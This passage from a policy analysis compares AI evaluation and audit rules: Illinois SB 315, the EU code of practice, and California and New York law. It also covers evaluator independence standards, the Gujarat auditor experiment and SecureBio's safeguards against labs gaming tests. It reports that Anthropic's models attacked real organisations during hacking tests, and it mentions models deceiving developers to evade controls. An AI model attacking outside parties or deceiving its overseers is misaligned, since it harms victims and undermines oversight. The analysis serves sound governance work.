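METR has also been investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during hacking tests. In September, METR and Anthropic agreed on an initial period of eight weeks. If the work began that month, the period ended by late November, but METR had not listed a report on the investigation as of December 5. They may have extended the investigation, or Anthropic may still be reviewing the report.

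That report should need fewer redactions than the one on research speed, since Anthropic has already published a lot about what its models did, and an account of an attack reveals little about how to train a better model. Anthropic could reasonably remove the victims' names and the details of any unrepaired security flaws. If it also removed most of the evidence about why the models attacked, protecting training secrets would be a much weaker explanation.

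## What laws and standards require of outside evaluators

METR studied OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies chose to invite it. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year. A European code of practice already calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but labs don't have to sign it. Labs and evaluators have also written voluntary standards, which differ on how independent of the lab an evaluator should be.

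### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on July 6, 2026, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, those of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on this framework and on the safety reports that accompany new models.

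An auditor can do all of this without testing a model. Suppose a lab promises in its framework to ask every new model 200 questions about biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the lab asked all 200 and reported the results accurately. But if the questions are too easy to reveal any danger, the lab may still have complied with both its framework and the act.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but the term can't include an ordinary audit fee, which the act allows. If the term means ownership, Meta could not hire Scale, which it partly owns, but Google could hire Gray Swan, which already sells Google other testing.

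The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for AI safety. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, is working on standards for AI safety audits, according to Fortune.

Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the lab can make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The trade secret exemption alone would probably cover much of what Anthropic cut from METR's November report.

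State officials might see no more of the report than the public does. The act gives them the redacted copy and, on request, access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes have one. But the act doesn't clearly entitle them to it.

A lab that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a court counted each missed audit as one violation, skipping three in a row would cost at most $7 million, and a lab would probably worry more about the bad publicity than the fines.

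### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet those duties. Developers that don't sign the code have to show compliance in some other way, and Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

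Signatories to the code agree to have independent external evaluators test the model itself, which the Illinois act doesn't require. These evaluators must not depend on the lab for money, operations or management, and the lab must not control their conclusions. This definition covers more kinds of dependence than the Illinois act does. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one lab would presumably fail and one that earned 5% would presumably pass, but the code sets no threshold between them.

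The code is more specific about working conditions. Evaluators should get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse the tests. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours, although it had built its simulations in advance.

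A lab can skip outside evaluation if a model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, which the lab judges for itself using benchmark scores and other evidence. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

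The second exception makes sense in a field with few evaluators, but a lab could benefit from it by offering evaluators bad terms. If a lab insists on approving every publication and the three qualified organisations decline, the lab has searched and failed to appoint anyone. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, would decide whether that counts as a genuine search.

The European code gives the public less information than the Illinois act does, but it gives officials more. Signatories publish only a summary of their safety report, and only where they consider this necessary to deal with the risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the full report, including a section for external evaluations, with no redactions except those that national security law requires.

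Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois act's audit requirement as a notable difference from those laws, which the act otherwise follows closely. All three laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in assessing a new model. A lab in California could apparently comply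 by truthfully reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk | Developers above the same thresholds as in Illinois |
| Outside check | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 | Tests of the model, with two exceptions | None |
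| Independence | No financial interest either way; fee not tied to the result | No financial, operational or management dependence | No definition |
| Who selects and pays | The lab does both | The lab selects; no rule on who pays | The lab, if it uses anyone |
| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted audit report | A summary of the lab's own report, where necessary | The lab's account of how it used third parties |
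| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York |

More mandatory audits may follow. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want them. According to Anthropic, AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, though the pledge is not a law.

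None of these rules lets an outside evaluator stop a release. Under the European code, the lab considers an evaluator's findings but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The Illinois audit is annual and not tied to any launch, so an auditor could discover in November that a lab had released a model in February without running a test it had promised.

### Standards by labs and by evaluators

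The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its member labs do or have considered doing, and does not set binding standards. The report calls independent judgement and methods valuable, but it has no rule on who pays or who controls publication, and it leaves funding models to future work. The Forum also accepts that a lab's own employees can take part in some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests.

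The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, mostly covers evaluators' relationship with the lab. Under its conditions, an organisation working inside a lab must not be owned or governed by a frontier AI developer, have other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. It must keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and be open about its methods, its access and the terms of its work. The letter also calls for each lab to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

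These conditions would exclude companies that the Frontier Model Forum's report would allow, such as Gray Swan, Surge and Scale, which all sell labs other services. They would also exclude a lab's own staff, however separate their team was. The difference reflects what each group wants from an assessment. A lab that mainly wants to find flaws can benefit from a colleague with fresh ideas, but the public has little reason to trust that colleague's assurance that a model is safe.

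The AI Evaluator Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, dated December 2025 according to *Governance*, a web page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his main example, during an evaluation, a lab offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary, and the evaluator also fears that a critical report will end his access.

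Bak-Coleman's points about job offers and future access are sound. An evaluator can obey a ban on payment tied to results and still hope that a favorable report will lead to a better job. But Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", and many of the forum's members exist because of such warnings. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is weaker evidence of bias. It describes shared funders and overlapping careers among the forum's twelve members, but these don't establish that any particular finding was wrong.

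*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses rotating evaluators between labs and requiring them to wait before joining a lab they have assessed. With rotation, a new team has to learn each lab's systems, and waiting periods could make evaluators harder to recruit. The paper considers a total ban on evaluators with past connections to labs impractical, and favours disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. Disclosure would at least reveal a pending job offer, which readers could consider when judging the report.

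### Does it matter who pays?

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

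The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- engineers returned to some of the plants soon afterwards and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

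Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

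The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

This is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest and reduce the harm they measure. The evidence about the effect of payment alone is weaker, because the new rules introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The auditors may have become honest mainly because someone might check their numbers.

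The Gujarat rules would be harder to apply to AI. Many firms could measure smoke, but a lab that needs an evaluator for biological risks may have only a few to choose from, some with conflicts of interest. Engineers can repeat a smoke reading in an afternoon, and a second evaluator could repeat a benchmark almost as easily if the lab provided the same version of the model. But repeating METR's study of Anthropic would take another team months.

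Access is a bigger obstacle. Random assignment would stop a lab from choosing a lenient evaluator, but the lab could still hinder a strict one by providing a slow connection and only half the documents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that labs control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay for one. Central payment would therefore help most if evaluators also had a legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give auditors.

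Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution, and a regulator that could act when a plant exceeded it. None of the AI rules sets a comparable limit on how dangerous a model can be, so even an honest evaluation may change nothing.

The closest proposal for AI is the labs' common fund described by Tech Policy Press. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any one lab, but if the Forum also chose them, they would have reason to please the labs as a group. It would be better for a public body to choose them. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its act, so legislators could extend that system to collect audit fees and let the state assign the auditors.

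### SecureBio's safeguards

SecureBio accepts labs' money but protects itself by never tying funding to the results. It also follows AEF-1 and its own rules, some of which address the problems that arose with FrontierMath.

SecureBio keeps a held-out set of tasks and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. It also withholds the solutions to its other private tasks from labs and reports only overall scores, so that a lab can't find out which questions its model failed and train for them. Its tests include canary strings, unusual pieces of text that can be searched for to find leaked copies.

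Other rules require SecureBio to publish its own report or statement alongside the lab's when the results are suitable for the public, so that the lab can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context. SecureBio must also disclose which versions of a model it tested, whether its access was sufficient, and whether redactions affect the conclusions.

These safeguards make it hard for a lab to game the test or hide a bad result, but they do less to constrain its choice of evaluator. A lab that disliked SecureBio's last report could hire someone else for the next model, and SecureBio's principles don't limit how much of its income can come from one lab. Refusing payment wouldn't remove this problem, since METR also depends on being invited back.

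Payment probably matters most when an evaluator would struggle to survive without one customer and nobody checks its work. The Gujarat auditors were in that position. SecureBio is less exposed because it does some assessments for free and discloses enough for readers to question its methods, though they still can't repeat its private tests.

### Could voluntary testing delay regulation?

Some critics think outside evaluators do harm even when their reports are accurate. They argue that finding a dangerous ability is useful only if someone is required to act on it, and they know of no release that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed. In their view, tests that labs are free to ignore use up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

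They also object that evaluation lets a lab continue unless an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the lab should have to show that the model is safe. Evaluators who need access avoid criticising labs in public, and politicians may mistake their silence for reassurance.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring tests is hard to pass or enforce until someone knows how to do them. Once evaluators exist, legislators only have to make their work compulsory. Defenders also point to existing regulation, including laws in Europe, California and New York, and believe that evaluators' work helped bring it about.

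Illinois offers some support for this reply. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the bill passed the House 110-0 and the Senate 52-5 in May 2026, after several years of voluntary evaluations. Those evaluations evidently didn't persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. But nobody can tell whether legislators would have passed a stricter law, such as a ban on releasing models that fail a test, if labs had never invited evaluators.

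The critics' point about the burden of proof remains strong. Under the Illinois act, a lab must follow its own framework but doesn't have to prove to anyone outside that a model is safe enough to release. The European code comes closer to requiring this, since signatories must send the AI Office a report explaining why they decided to go ahead. This supports stronger laws, but those laws would still need people who know how to test models, and there would be fewer such people if voluntary evaluation stopped now.

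The two sides could test their disagreement by checking how labs use evaluations in politics. The critics would have good evidence if labs repeatedly cited voluntary testing as a reason to reject mandatory audits, and legislators agreed. If a lab supported making its own voluntary practices compulsory, that would be evidence for the defenders.

### Vendors, shared suppliers and freelancers

These rules hardly apply to the companies that supply labs with data. In Illinois, a lab's framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It doesn't have to cover training data or test questions held by a vendor, the kind of material thieves may have taken from Mercor. The European code requires outside evaluators to have suitable security, but evaluators are only one kind of supplier. It also calls for background checks on contractors who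 could get access to unreleased weights, but a freelancer who writes rubrics never sees the weights. The code calls for checks on whether anyone has tampered with training data too, but these don't prevent theft.

Illinois law would probably not have required a lab to report the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Labs must report an incident within 72 hours if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. Nothing in the public accounts of Irregular's incidents clearly meets these criteria. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office once they know their model was involved. Some of the incidents might qualify, though an attack on a poorly protected website may not be serious enough. The detailed requirement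 to check that a test machine is offline comes from Anthropic's private rules for testers.

None of the rules limits how many labs can share a supplier, and the evaluators' request that each lab admit several organisations could increase sharing. If four labs each invited three evaluators and only six were qualified, each evaluator would hold two labs' secrets on average, whereas none would need to hold more than one lab's if each lab invited only one. A second opinion may be worth that risk, but it would make the evaluators' security more important.

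Freelancers get some protection if they report dangers, but none of these rules covers their pay or their exposure to disturbing material, so for complaints about those they would have to rely on ordinary employment law. The Illinois act's own whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents. A separate change to the state's Whistleblower Act protects people who report violations in good faith, according to LegiScan, but a freelancer might first have to prove that she counts as an employee, the question at issue in the lawsuits against Scale and Mercor. The European code is broader. One of its signs of a healthy company culture is that a lab doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the lab. That could include someone on Outlier who told the authorities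 that a model was giving usable advice on weapons.
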